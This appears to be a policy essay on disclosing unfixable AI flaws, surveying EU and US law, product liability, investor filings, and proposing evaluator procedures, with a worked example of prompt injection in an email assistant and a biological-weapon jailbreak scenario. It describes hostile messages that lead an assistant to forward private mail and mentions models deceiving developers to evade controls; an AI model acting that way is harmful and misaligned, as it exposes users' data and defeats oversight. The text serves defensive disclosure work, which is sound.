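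A separate rule already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' law firm summary, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. This duty, too, applies only after an incident has happened.

### The Code of Practice

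Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a signatory must give the AI Office a model report before putting such a model on the market. The report describes the systemic risks the developer identified, its analysis of them and its mitigations.

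The developer must also explain in the report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. This makes the Code more useful than the incident rules for non-actionable findings. Suppose a developer told the AI Office that its model was safe to release because its filters stopped people getting help with biological weapons. A universal jailbreak that defeated those filters would undermine this explanation, even if nobody had used the jailbreak to cause harm and the developer could not fix it.

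The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could argue that publishing a flaw nobody can mitigate isn't necessary for mitigation. The word "assess" better supports publication, because outside researchers could help measure a risk they couldn't reduce.

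### Vulnerabilities that attackers already use

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, even if no fix exists. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours. The warning goes to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, so the manufacturer never has to file one if no measure becomes available.

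NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page shows that the reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, while most of the law's other requirements start in December 2027. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty also covers products sold before then. The duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, and a customer's complaint or a news story can start the time limit for reporting.

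This is also one of the few laws that require users to be warned. The manufacturer must tell affected users about the exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, about anything they can do to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the authorities may.

The duty to report doesn't apply until there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. An evaluator who tests the email assistant in good faith isn't a malicious actor, so the finding alone doesn't trigger the duty. The law covers a cloud service only if it supports a product, such as an app on the doctor's phone, so an assistant that runs entirely on a website may fall outside it.

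In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security experts published an open letter against this reporting duty. They objected that it would give dozens of government agencies access to a constantly updated list of unpatched vulnerabilities, which criminals might steal and governments might use for spying. They also feared that the rule would discourage good-faith research. They wanted manufacturers to report only vulnerabilities that had a mitigation, within 72 hours of the mitigation's release, and agencies to be banned from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

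EU lawmakers responded mainly by adding safeguards. They kept the 24-hour deadline but exempted flaws found in good-faith testing, and they allowed the national team that receives a report to delay passing it on. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the exploit, much like an existence notice between government bodies. The Commission has since adopted more detailed rules on these delays, according to *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The guide still calls the list an "extraordinary target".

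The experts' proposal would have been a poor rule for flaws that can't be fixed, because manufacturers would never have had to report them. Their worry about theft is also weaker for exploited flaws than for secret ones, since at least one attacker already has the method. But a stolen entry about an unfixable flaw would stay useful to thieves for years. Authorities probably need few technical details to warn people about such a flaw, so it would be sensible to store as few as possible.

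From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to ensure, based on a risk assessment, that the products they sell have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this could ban the sale of any assistant that is vulnerable to prompt injection. Regulators will more likely accept restrictions that make the weakness hard to exploit, though the text is open to interpretation.

### State laws in the United States

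California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual death, injury or large-scale damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which the developer must report if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A newly discovered jailbreak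 wouldn't normally count as a critical incident.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Details of an unfixed flaw could easily qualify. But the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers may therefore learn that something is missing without learning that it is a flaw.

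Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore break the law by claiming to have fixed a dangerous jailbreak when it had only blocked one version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

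New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including on redactions, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote require a large developer to publish how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The law's annual independent audit checks compliance with these requirements. It could reveal that a developer ignored its own procedure for unfixed flaws, but it isn't a search for flaws. If a developer's framework is vague about what happens when no mitigation works, the developer could pass the audit without disclosing any flaws.

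### Does a warning excuse a dangerous product?

American courts were dealing with products that nobody can make safe long before legislators took up AI. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 402A, a company that sells an unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the harm the product causes, even if the company was careful. Comment k makes an exception for useful products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which sometimes had very serious side effects but protected people from a disease that is nearly always fatal. Such a product isn't defective if the company prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings.

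The comment k defence would probably fail for the email assistant, even though the assistant's flaw can't be fixed. Courts apply the defence mostly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. The assistant saves the doctor some time, which is a much smaller benefit than the lives the vaccine saved. The mail service could also make the assistant much safer by removing its ability to send mail, so it couldn't easily claim that the danger is unavoidable.

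Under the later *Restatement (Third)*, a company that could reasonably design a danger out of its product must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. This is partly because people miss or forget warnings, and partly because a warning doesn't protect a bystander, such as a patient whose letters the assistant reads. Warnings protect a seller most from liability when no reasonable safer design exists.

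Sellers can also have a duty to warn after the sale, which matters because evaluators often find flaws in products that people already use. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a court asks whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of the danger;
- a warning would reach those people and they could act on it;
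- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost of warning them.

The third condition is that the recipient can act on the warning, so the answer depends on who the recipient is. The mail service knows who its customers are, and the doctor can switch the assistant off, so the duty to warn could well apply to them. The patients have a much weaker claim to a warning, because the mail service doesn't know who they are and they can do little about the danger. They may have a moral right to know about it, but this rule doesn't make that a legal right. States also differ on whether they recognise a duty to warn after a sale.

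### Software and the new EU directive

Product liability developed around physical goods, and American courts have often treated software as a service or as information instead, but this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This early ruling in one case doesn't settle the question for other courts.

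The new EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI and software that people use through the cloud, but exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

Under the directive, a company can't make a defective product safe merely by adding a warning. Courts consider the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the instructions are only one factor. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense doesn't cover a flaw that evaluators have found but can't fix. Courts will also be able to order companies to hand over evidence, which gives those that already fear written reports of flaws another reason to worry.

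The directive still wouldn't help most victims of the email assistant. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. A stranger who reads a patient's letters causes none of these, and a doctor's deleted messages are professional data. The patient might have a claim under data protection law.

### What companies tell investors

Listed companies in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, whether or not the companies can fix them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, identified the companies that provided or deployed the systems involved, and gathered 18,229 filings from 328 of those companies.

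The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 kinds of risk. A human who checked 100 of the incidents agreed closely with the main model's labels. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident, so they could see whether the company had disclosed that kind of risk.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
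|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had disclosed the kind of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, which include security vulnerabilities and false information, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Chance doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers shuffled the kinds of risk among each company's incidents, the expected share of social harms matching an earlier disclosure was 29 percent, but the actual share was 1 percent. Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents whose risk companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

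Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose harms to other people mainly when those harms could cost the company money. The pattern of disclosure fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure costs, so companies may also have left out some risks that mattered to investors.

Even when a company discloses a risk, readers may learn very little. In January 2026 Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". This is an existence notice of a sort, but the filing presents the danger as hypothetical. Companies also rarely add detail after an incident. They disclosed the relevant risk both before and after 845 incidents, but after 746 of these they either left the passage unchanged or reworded it without adding anything about that risk. They reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases.

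The study counts a match if a filing mentions the same general kind of risk, so it probably overstates how much companies disclose. Its databases rely on news coverage, which misses many incidents, and it leaves out companies that don't file with the US regulator. OpenAI, one of those companies, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The study also covers only harm that has already happened, so it can't measure how many internal findings companies kept from investors. A missing disclosure also doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because a risk can be serious for the public but too small to matter to investors in a very large company.

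### Evaluators and users

Nearly all of these duties fall on the companies that make or sell AI. They generally don't require an independent evaluator who finds an unfixed flaw to tell anyone. This is probably sensible, since a legal duty to report could discourage people from looking for flaws. The law also gives little help to evaluators who do want to report, which is the larger problem.

Evaluators have a few official ways to report a finding. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability to the authorities. California's emergency office must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, though a finding without an incident may not qualify. In the EU, people can complain to the authorities if they think a company has broken the AI Act. But an unfixed flaw isn't necessarily a violation, and an evaluator may not know enough about the company's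 safeguards to tell whether it is one.

One new EU rule gives outside reports some legal weight. From December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus explains that companies should respond when someone reports a way around those safeguards, as far as is reasonable for the system and the way it was released. It mentions open-source releases, where a company can do much less. The rule doesn't require a perfect filter, so a company can comply without solving jailbreaks in general.

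Legal protection for people who report safety findings is narrow. SB 53 protects a developer's employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It doesn't give the same protection to contractors or outside researchers, who do much of the testing.

Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models responsibly and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. A developer could use this exception to block the text of an unfixable weapons jailbreak for years, but would have trouble using it to block a short notice that the safeguards had failed.

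## How should an evaluator report a finding that has no fix?

The law leaves most decisions about an unfixed flaw to the evaluator who found it. The evaluator must decide who hears about it, how much detail each recipient gets, when the public hears, and what goes into the report. Researchers have proposed approaches to all of these decisions, but mostly for flaws that can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, for example, describe a limited embargo that gives developers "reasonable time to fix" a jailbreak.

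### Who should hear about it?

The developer should nearly always be among the first to hear about the finding, because it can restrict or withdraw the model and knows which fixes it has tried. But if the evaluator tells nobody else, the developer alone decides whether anyone acts, and it has commercial reasons to leave the product as it is.

Other developers often need to know too, since they may share the flaw, have a partial fix for it, or be about to launch a product that has it.

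But each extra recipient could leak the finding. Suppose each has a hypothetical 2 percent chance of leaking it during an embargo, independent of the others. With 12 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. With 40, it is about 55 percent. Recipients can leak only what they have, so an evaluator could tell 40 companies that the flaw exists and send working examples to only two of them.

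The basic case for tiered disclosure is that people can often use a general description of a finding without its sensitive details. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. They were discussing models of how AI could cause harm, but the same seems true of reports about flaws. For example, once a mail service knows that the model behind its assistant may follow instructions in any text it reads, it can redesign the assistant without knowing the wording of every message that worked.

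Participants also suggested matching the level of detail to each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. That would suit government bodies, but most deployers have neither, and they are often the ones who can restrict a product. It would be better to ask what each recipient could do with each additional detail.

### A central organisation, or one form for everyone

Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would send reports to everyone from training data suppliers to app makers, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to wait before publication and handle requests for extensions.

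Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify who submits each report, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also help developers share mitigations, for instance by hosting data for training filters. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by developers, and release statistics on each model.

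A clearinghouse would make it much harder for one company to bury a finding or play down its severity. But it would also store dangerous information, and Longpre and colleagues warn that attackers could target any such collection. Records of ordinary flaws would become less useful to thieves as companies fixed them, but records of flaws without a fix would accumulate.

One of the proposed statistics, the time developers take to fix a jailbreak, could also hide these flaws. If a developer fixed eight jailbreaks in 20 days each and never fixed two others, its average time would still be 20 days. The clearinghouse would need to list the two open cases separately and say how long each has been open.

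Sinha and colleagues oppose separate disclosure centres for AI because attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it, and security organisations have decades of experience coordinating repairs. But Longpre and colleagues list the scope of CERT/CC, one of those organisations, as vulnerabilities, so a report that a model treats a group unfairly might not qualify if no attacker is involved.

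FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, works with existing organisations by sending one report to many of them. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone use it maliciously?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI directs the evaluator to the proper authorities instead, because possessing such material can be a crime. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The evaluator can download the finished report and send it privately, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which avoids the clearinghouse's problem with theft.

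Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through the AI supply chain. An evaluator who used FLARE-AI to report the email assistant should therefore also contact the mail service directly. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe a system that could help, in which organizations subscribe to tagged reports. Meta, for example, would subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. This should work well for a flaw in one model, but a report about prompt injection in general would match almost every tag.

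### Taking the finding higher

If the developer does nothing, the evaluator may need to take the finding to someone more senior than the staff who received the report. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for the company's response. This is easy to arrange, but that person may want to play down an expensive finding or may lack the authority to act on it.

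The evaluator would next take the finding to a body such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps only if the body is independent of management and can make the company act. A government may be able to investigate and order changes, but reporting to one would make developers warier of evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board, but they don't specify exact criteria for escalation. "Unresolved" is a poor criterion for flaws that nobody can fix, because every such flaw would meet it immediately. It would be better to escalate if, by an agreed date, the developer has neither restricted the product nor explained in writing why it won't. Without a written explanation, an evaluator who has finished an assessment may not learn what the developer did.

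### How much detail should the evaluator publish?

Evaluators who publish nothing avoid helping attackers, and developers may be more willing to work with them, but the public then can't press the developer to act. When a flaw has no fix, publishing only that an assessment took place, with its purpose and dates, may be worse than publishing nothing. Charnock and colleagues warn that people could take such a statement as evidence that the developer's practices are adequate. Customers would know that experts had examined the product without knowing that they had found a weakness nobody could remove.

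A summary report gives the main findings, the access the evaluators had, and their recommendations. It is quicker to check for sensitive information than a detailed report, but readers can't judge the evidence. The developer may also press the evaluator to omit a near miss because it harmed nobody, even if it revealed an important weakness. An unfixed flaw that attackers haven't used yet would be easy to omit for the same reason. A detailed report lets readers judge the evidence and helps other developers learn from it, but it takes more work and is more likely to expose something dangerous.

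An existence notice can be much shorter than either kind of report. To be useful to customers, it should name the product, describe the possible harm and give at least one step they can take. A notice that "a leading AI assistant has a security weakness" would worry people without helping them.

Naming the product tells attackers where to look, so the evaluator should test a draft of the notice before publishing it. Even a crude comparison between two people is better than guessing. For example, one skilled colleague could try to reproduce the attack from the draft while another tries with only the product's name. If both need a week, the notice probably adds little to the danger. If the first needs an hour while the second needs a week, the evaluator should remove some detail.

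Some evidence is too dangerous to publish but still needs independent checking. Managed access, as in the DNA-screening case, allows such checking. If the flaw stays unfixed, though, somebody might have to judge applications for decades. Established institutions would also qualify more easily than a small company that needed the data just as much.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

If an evaluator announces in 2028 that they knew about a flaw in 2026, outsiders would have to take their word for it. A cryptographic commitment published in 2026 would let outsiders check the claim.

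1. The evaluator writes a report, m, and generates a long random number, r.
2. The evaluator joins the two and computes c = H(r ‖ m). Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of practically any length into a string of 256 bits.
3. The evaluator publishes c somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and keeps r and m secret.
4. Later, the evaluator reveals r and m. Anyone can compute the hash and compare it with c.

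The evaluator can't substitute a different report later, because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Attackers can't work backwards from c to the report either. Without the random number, someone could hash guesses at the likely wording and look for a match, and an ordinary computer could try a billion short guesses within minutes. A 256-bit random number makes this search infeasible, because it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

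If a flaw has no fix, the evaluator may never want to reveal the whole report, so it makes sense to commit to each part separately, using a new random number for each. The evaluator could then reveal the description of the flaw and keep the working examples secret.

A commitment shows that someone held a document by a certain date, but the document could still be wrong. A dishonest evaluator could also commit to one report that calls a model safe and another that calls it dangerous, then reveal only the one that turned out to be right. A numbered public list of all the evaluator's commitments would make this trick easier to spot. The evaluator would still need to publish a notice, because readers can't learn about the finding from a string of random-looking characters.

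### When should the public hear?

Security researchers commonly set a fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch under the policy it announced in July 2025. If the vendor releases a patch in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that people can install it. Otherwise it publishes the details when the deadline passes, or up to 14 days later if a patch is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

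Under the same policy, Project Zero began a trial of early announcements. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. Everyone can then see how long the vendor has known. But the announcement doesn't describe the harm, so users have little to act on.

A deadline pushes vendors to work faster and stops them from delaying publication indefinitely. But if the flaw is still unfixed when the deadline passes, publishing full details may help attackers much more than defenders, as the earlier calculation showed.

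An embargo that lasts until someone fixes the flaw will never end if a fix is impossible, even if nobody intends that. Suppose instead that a fix is possible, and the chance that somebody finds it is 10 percent in any year. The average wait is then ten years, and the chance that the flaw is still secret after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At every annual review, the expected wait is still ten years, so an argument for waiting one more year that succeeded at the first review will sound equally good at the ninth.

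This rule also rewards the wrong behaviour. A developer that puts little effort into a repair gets a longer period of secrecy.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that unpatchable AI flaws may need longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more people, especially when they affect open-source models. This makes sense if the recipients have work to do, as chip makers did before researchers published Spectre. A mail service, for example, might need three months to redesign a feature. But the evaluator should agree to an extension only if somebody can say what work it will allow and when that work will finish. If a model's weights are already published, a longer embargo can't help the developer repair the copies people have, though it might give another company time to cancel a similar release.

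Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by setting different dates for different amounts of detail. They could publish a notice that the flaw exists after 45 days, whatever the developer has done, and keep working examples private until a review finds that publishing them would do more good than harm. The 45 days would roughly match the EU Code of Practice's usual limit of 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days. The notice should come out sooner if attackers start using the flaw, or if the developer claims to have fixed it when it hasn't.

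Developers would feel less pressure under this arrangement than if they expected full publication on day 45. But an evaluator usually shouldn't publish a working attack that nobody can stop, and if a developer knows this, it won't take the threat of publication seriously.

### What should the report contain?

An evaluator using Longpre and Appel's standard form gives the affected system, relevant dates, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. If the flaw produces harmful outputs, the evaluator should also state how often they appear. These requirements are sensible for any flaw, but a report of a finding without a fix needs more information.

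The report should define the flaw class in terms another team can test, and list the known instances separately. Otherwise a developer could block the reported examples and treat the flaw as fixed. The evaluator should also distinguish systems they tested from systems they only suspect have the flaw.

The report should describe each attempted fix, who made it and how they tested it, so that other developers don't repeat the work or rely on a fix that fails. In the public version, it may be safer to leave out exactly how each fix failed.

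Each recipient also needs interim steps they can take. If the developer or deployer rejects a recommended restriction, the evaluator should record that. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to list recommendations that the developer hasn't yet addressed, and developers to publish their plans and their reasons for declining any. For an unfixed flaw, the list of unaddressed recommendations may be the most useful part of the report, because it shows customers which risks the company could have reduced.

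Finally, the report should set a review date and name the person responsible for the review. That person would check whether anyone has found a fix, whether attackers have discovered the flaw, and whether more detail would now help defenders. If nobody has the job, a temporary decision to withhold details can easily become permanent.

### Results before and after mitigation

The report should include results with and without safeguards where possible. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish or share both. The pre-mitigation test uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, to estimate what attackers could do if they got past every safeguard. The post-mitigation test uses the version customers get.

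Bowen and colleagues demonstrated the difference between knowledge and compliance on four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70 and 75 percent on about 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Reporting only knowledge would have made these two models look equally risky, while reporting only compliance would have put o1 level with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which complied about as rarely but scored only 45 percent on chemistry.

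Both results matter more when a flaw has no fix. If a developer can fix a flaw, customers mainly want to know whether the fix works. Without a fix, attackers may eventually get past the safeguards, so governments and deployers also need to know what the attackers would gain. Neither test shows the worst possible outcome, since testers may miss better attacks or fail to draw out everything the model can do.

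Bowen and colleagues argue that it is worth testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests even if it has no dangerous abilities, because the test shows whether the developer's safeguards are likely to work on a later, more capable model. They are replying to people who object that one good safety argument should be enough.

Outside evaluators often can't run the test before mitigation because developers keep unrestricted models private. Bowen and colleagues had the same problem, so they used multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models nearly always answered. A developer may have to build an unrestricted version for the test, and would then need to protect it from theft.

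At a minimum, Bowen and colleagues want companies to state publicly whether a model has crossed a set danger threshold. If publishing more would be unsafe, government institutes would receive the full methods and results and write a public summary. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that companies should consider publishing the raw scores. Scores are more informative because a model slightly over a threshold may be much less dangerous than one far over it. They could also help attackers choose the weakest product, but attackers can often find it by trying several.

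### What people have tried

Most of these proposals have had little or no testing on AI flaws, although several have a long history in software security.

| Proposal | Tried so far | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed public reports | METR's reports on AI companies | Quarterly reports with narrow limits on redaction |
| Escalation | Amazon's direct approach to the US government | An agreed route through the board to a government |
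| One report to many recipients | FLARE-AI, released in July 2026 after security researchers tested prototypes on real flaws | Evidence that it increases reporting |
| Clearinghouse | CERT/CC, mainly for software | A dedicated centre for AI flaws |
| Tiered disclosure | Managed access to the DNA-screening data | General rules on who gets which details |
| Existence notices | CERT/CC on classifiers; OpenAI on Atlas | An accepted format and deadline for AI flaws |
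| Longer timelines for unpatchable flaws | Spectre, while companies prepared mitigations | A rule for AI flaws, with an end date |
| Results before and after mitigation | OpenAI's report on o1 | A common standard for all developers |
| Cryptographic commitments | Cryptography and software security | Routine use by AI evaluators |

### A report on the email assistant

Suppose an evaluator sends 150 hostile messages to a test mailbox. The evaluator has also built a copy of the assistant on the same model, without the mail service's safeguards. In the copy, 60 of the messages make the assistant forward private correspondence. In the real product, six do, or 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 percent. When the evaluator removes the power to send mail, none do. (All the figures are invented.)

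The evaluator tells the developer and the mail service on the same day, because the mail service can restrict the assistant now, while the developer may spend months looking for a better training method. The developer also knows which other companies use its model, so the evaluator asks it to warn them. If a quick test shows that a competitor's model has the same weakness, the evaluator sends the competitor a description of the type of flaw and the messages that worked on the competitor's model.

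On the first day, the evaluator also publishes a commitment to the report. If neither company has given a substantive reply after two weeks, the evaluator contacts a senior safety employee at each. After 30 days, the evaluator writes to their boards. On day 45, the evaluator publishes the notice whether or not the companies have acted. The evaluator also sends a copy to a government cybersecurity agency, and sends the agency the full report if the companies refuse any restriction.

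| Recipient | What they hear | What the evaluator asks of them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including the working messages and failed repairs | Say what else it has tried; warn other companies that use the model | Day 1 |
| Mail service | The flaw class, the results, and enough working messages to test a restriction | Remove the power to send mail, or require approval | Day 1 |
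| Users | The possible harm, how often it happened in tests, and the setting that prevents it | Change the setting | Day 45, or earlier if the setting is ready |
| Public registry | Product and version, flaw class, results, restrictions adopted or refused, and review date | Keep the entry open until someone fixes the class | Day 45 |

The notice to users can be very short:

> Your email assistant may obey instructions hidden in messages from strangers. In our tests, 6 of 150 such messages made it forward private mail. There is no known fix. Turning off "Send on my behalf" in Settings prevents forwarding. We will update this notice within six months.

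This notice gives users one thing to do because general warnings about AI seem to have little effect on behaviour. Turning off the setting won't stop a hostile message from making the assistant delete mail or summarise it wrongly, so the registry entry should list those effects too. If the mail service hasn't provided the setting by day 45, the notice should advise users to switch the assistant off or keep sensitive matters out of the mailbox.

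The doctor's patients probably won't see the notice. The evaluator could ask the mail service to add a line to the doctor's outgoing mail saying that an AI assistant reads the replies, so worried patients could phone instead.

After six months, the evaluator repeats the test with the original messages and a new set. If the original messages no longer work but some of the new ones do, the registry can mark the old instances as fixed and leave the class open. If a new model resists both sets, the notice should list it as the version to choose.

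### If the flaw could help cause mass harm

Now suppose the finding is a jailbreak that gets a model to give useful help with a biological weapon. The public could do little with a warning, and one person with the method might do enormous harm, so most of the plan has to change.

The evaluator should tell the developer and a government institute about the finding at the same time. Reporting up through the company one level at a time could take weeks, which is too long to leave the model in use without a decision about restricting it. Other developers may be affected too, but the evaluator should give the method only to named staff who will test it, and shouldn't send the full report widely. The report can often include a specialist's assessment of the model's answers instead of the answers themselves.

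Officials also need to know whether other available models give the same help. Anthropic published such a comparison only after the government had restricted Claude Fable 5. If the first report included this comparison, officials would be less likely to overreact to a minor finding and could act faster on a serious one.

The evaluator should keep the method secret for as long as it would be dangerous, without setting an automatic publication date. A commitment is especially useful in this case because it preserves proof of what the evaluator knew. For results measured before mitigation, the public version should state only whether the model crossed the danger threshold, and the government should receive the scores.

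The existence notice is a harder decision, because naming the model may lead attackers to target it. If the developer hosts the model, the evaluator can delay the notice for a short fixed period while the developer restricts or withdraws the model. The evaluator can then announce that the safeguards failed a test, what the developer changed, and which authority has the details. If the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the existing copies, so the evaluator might announce that safeguards on published models of this kind can fail, and give the model's name only to governments and developers. Lawmakers could still use that information when deciding what to require of the next release.

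This plan relies heavily on the developer and the government. If neither acted on the evaluator's warning, the public might never learn of it. The evaluator should therefore set a date for publishing at least a minimal notice, even when the method has to stay secret indefinitely.

### If the evidence is weak

Suppose instead that the evaluator got the email assistant to forward mail twice in 20 attempts, on one version of the product. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent, and a mistake in the test could explain both successes. Testing many behaviours also produces false alarms. An evaluator who checks 40 behaviours, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, will get two on average even if the system is perfectly safe.

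The evaluator should still tell the developer and the mail service straight away, since they can check the result against their own records, but should describe it as tentative. A public notice that names the product can wait until another team has repeated the test. That wait needs a limit, perhaps 30 days, or a company that disliked the finding could keep delaying the notice by calling the finding inconclusive. If the company refuses to help, the evaluator can ask an outside team to repeat the test on the public product.

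If an evaluator finds a possible biological weapons jailbreak, waiting for certainty could do far more harm than a false alarm. The evaluator should tell the developer and the government institute on the first day, say that the result is unconfirmed, and give a date by which a second team will have repeated the test.
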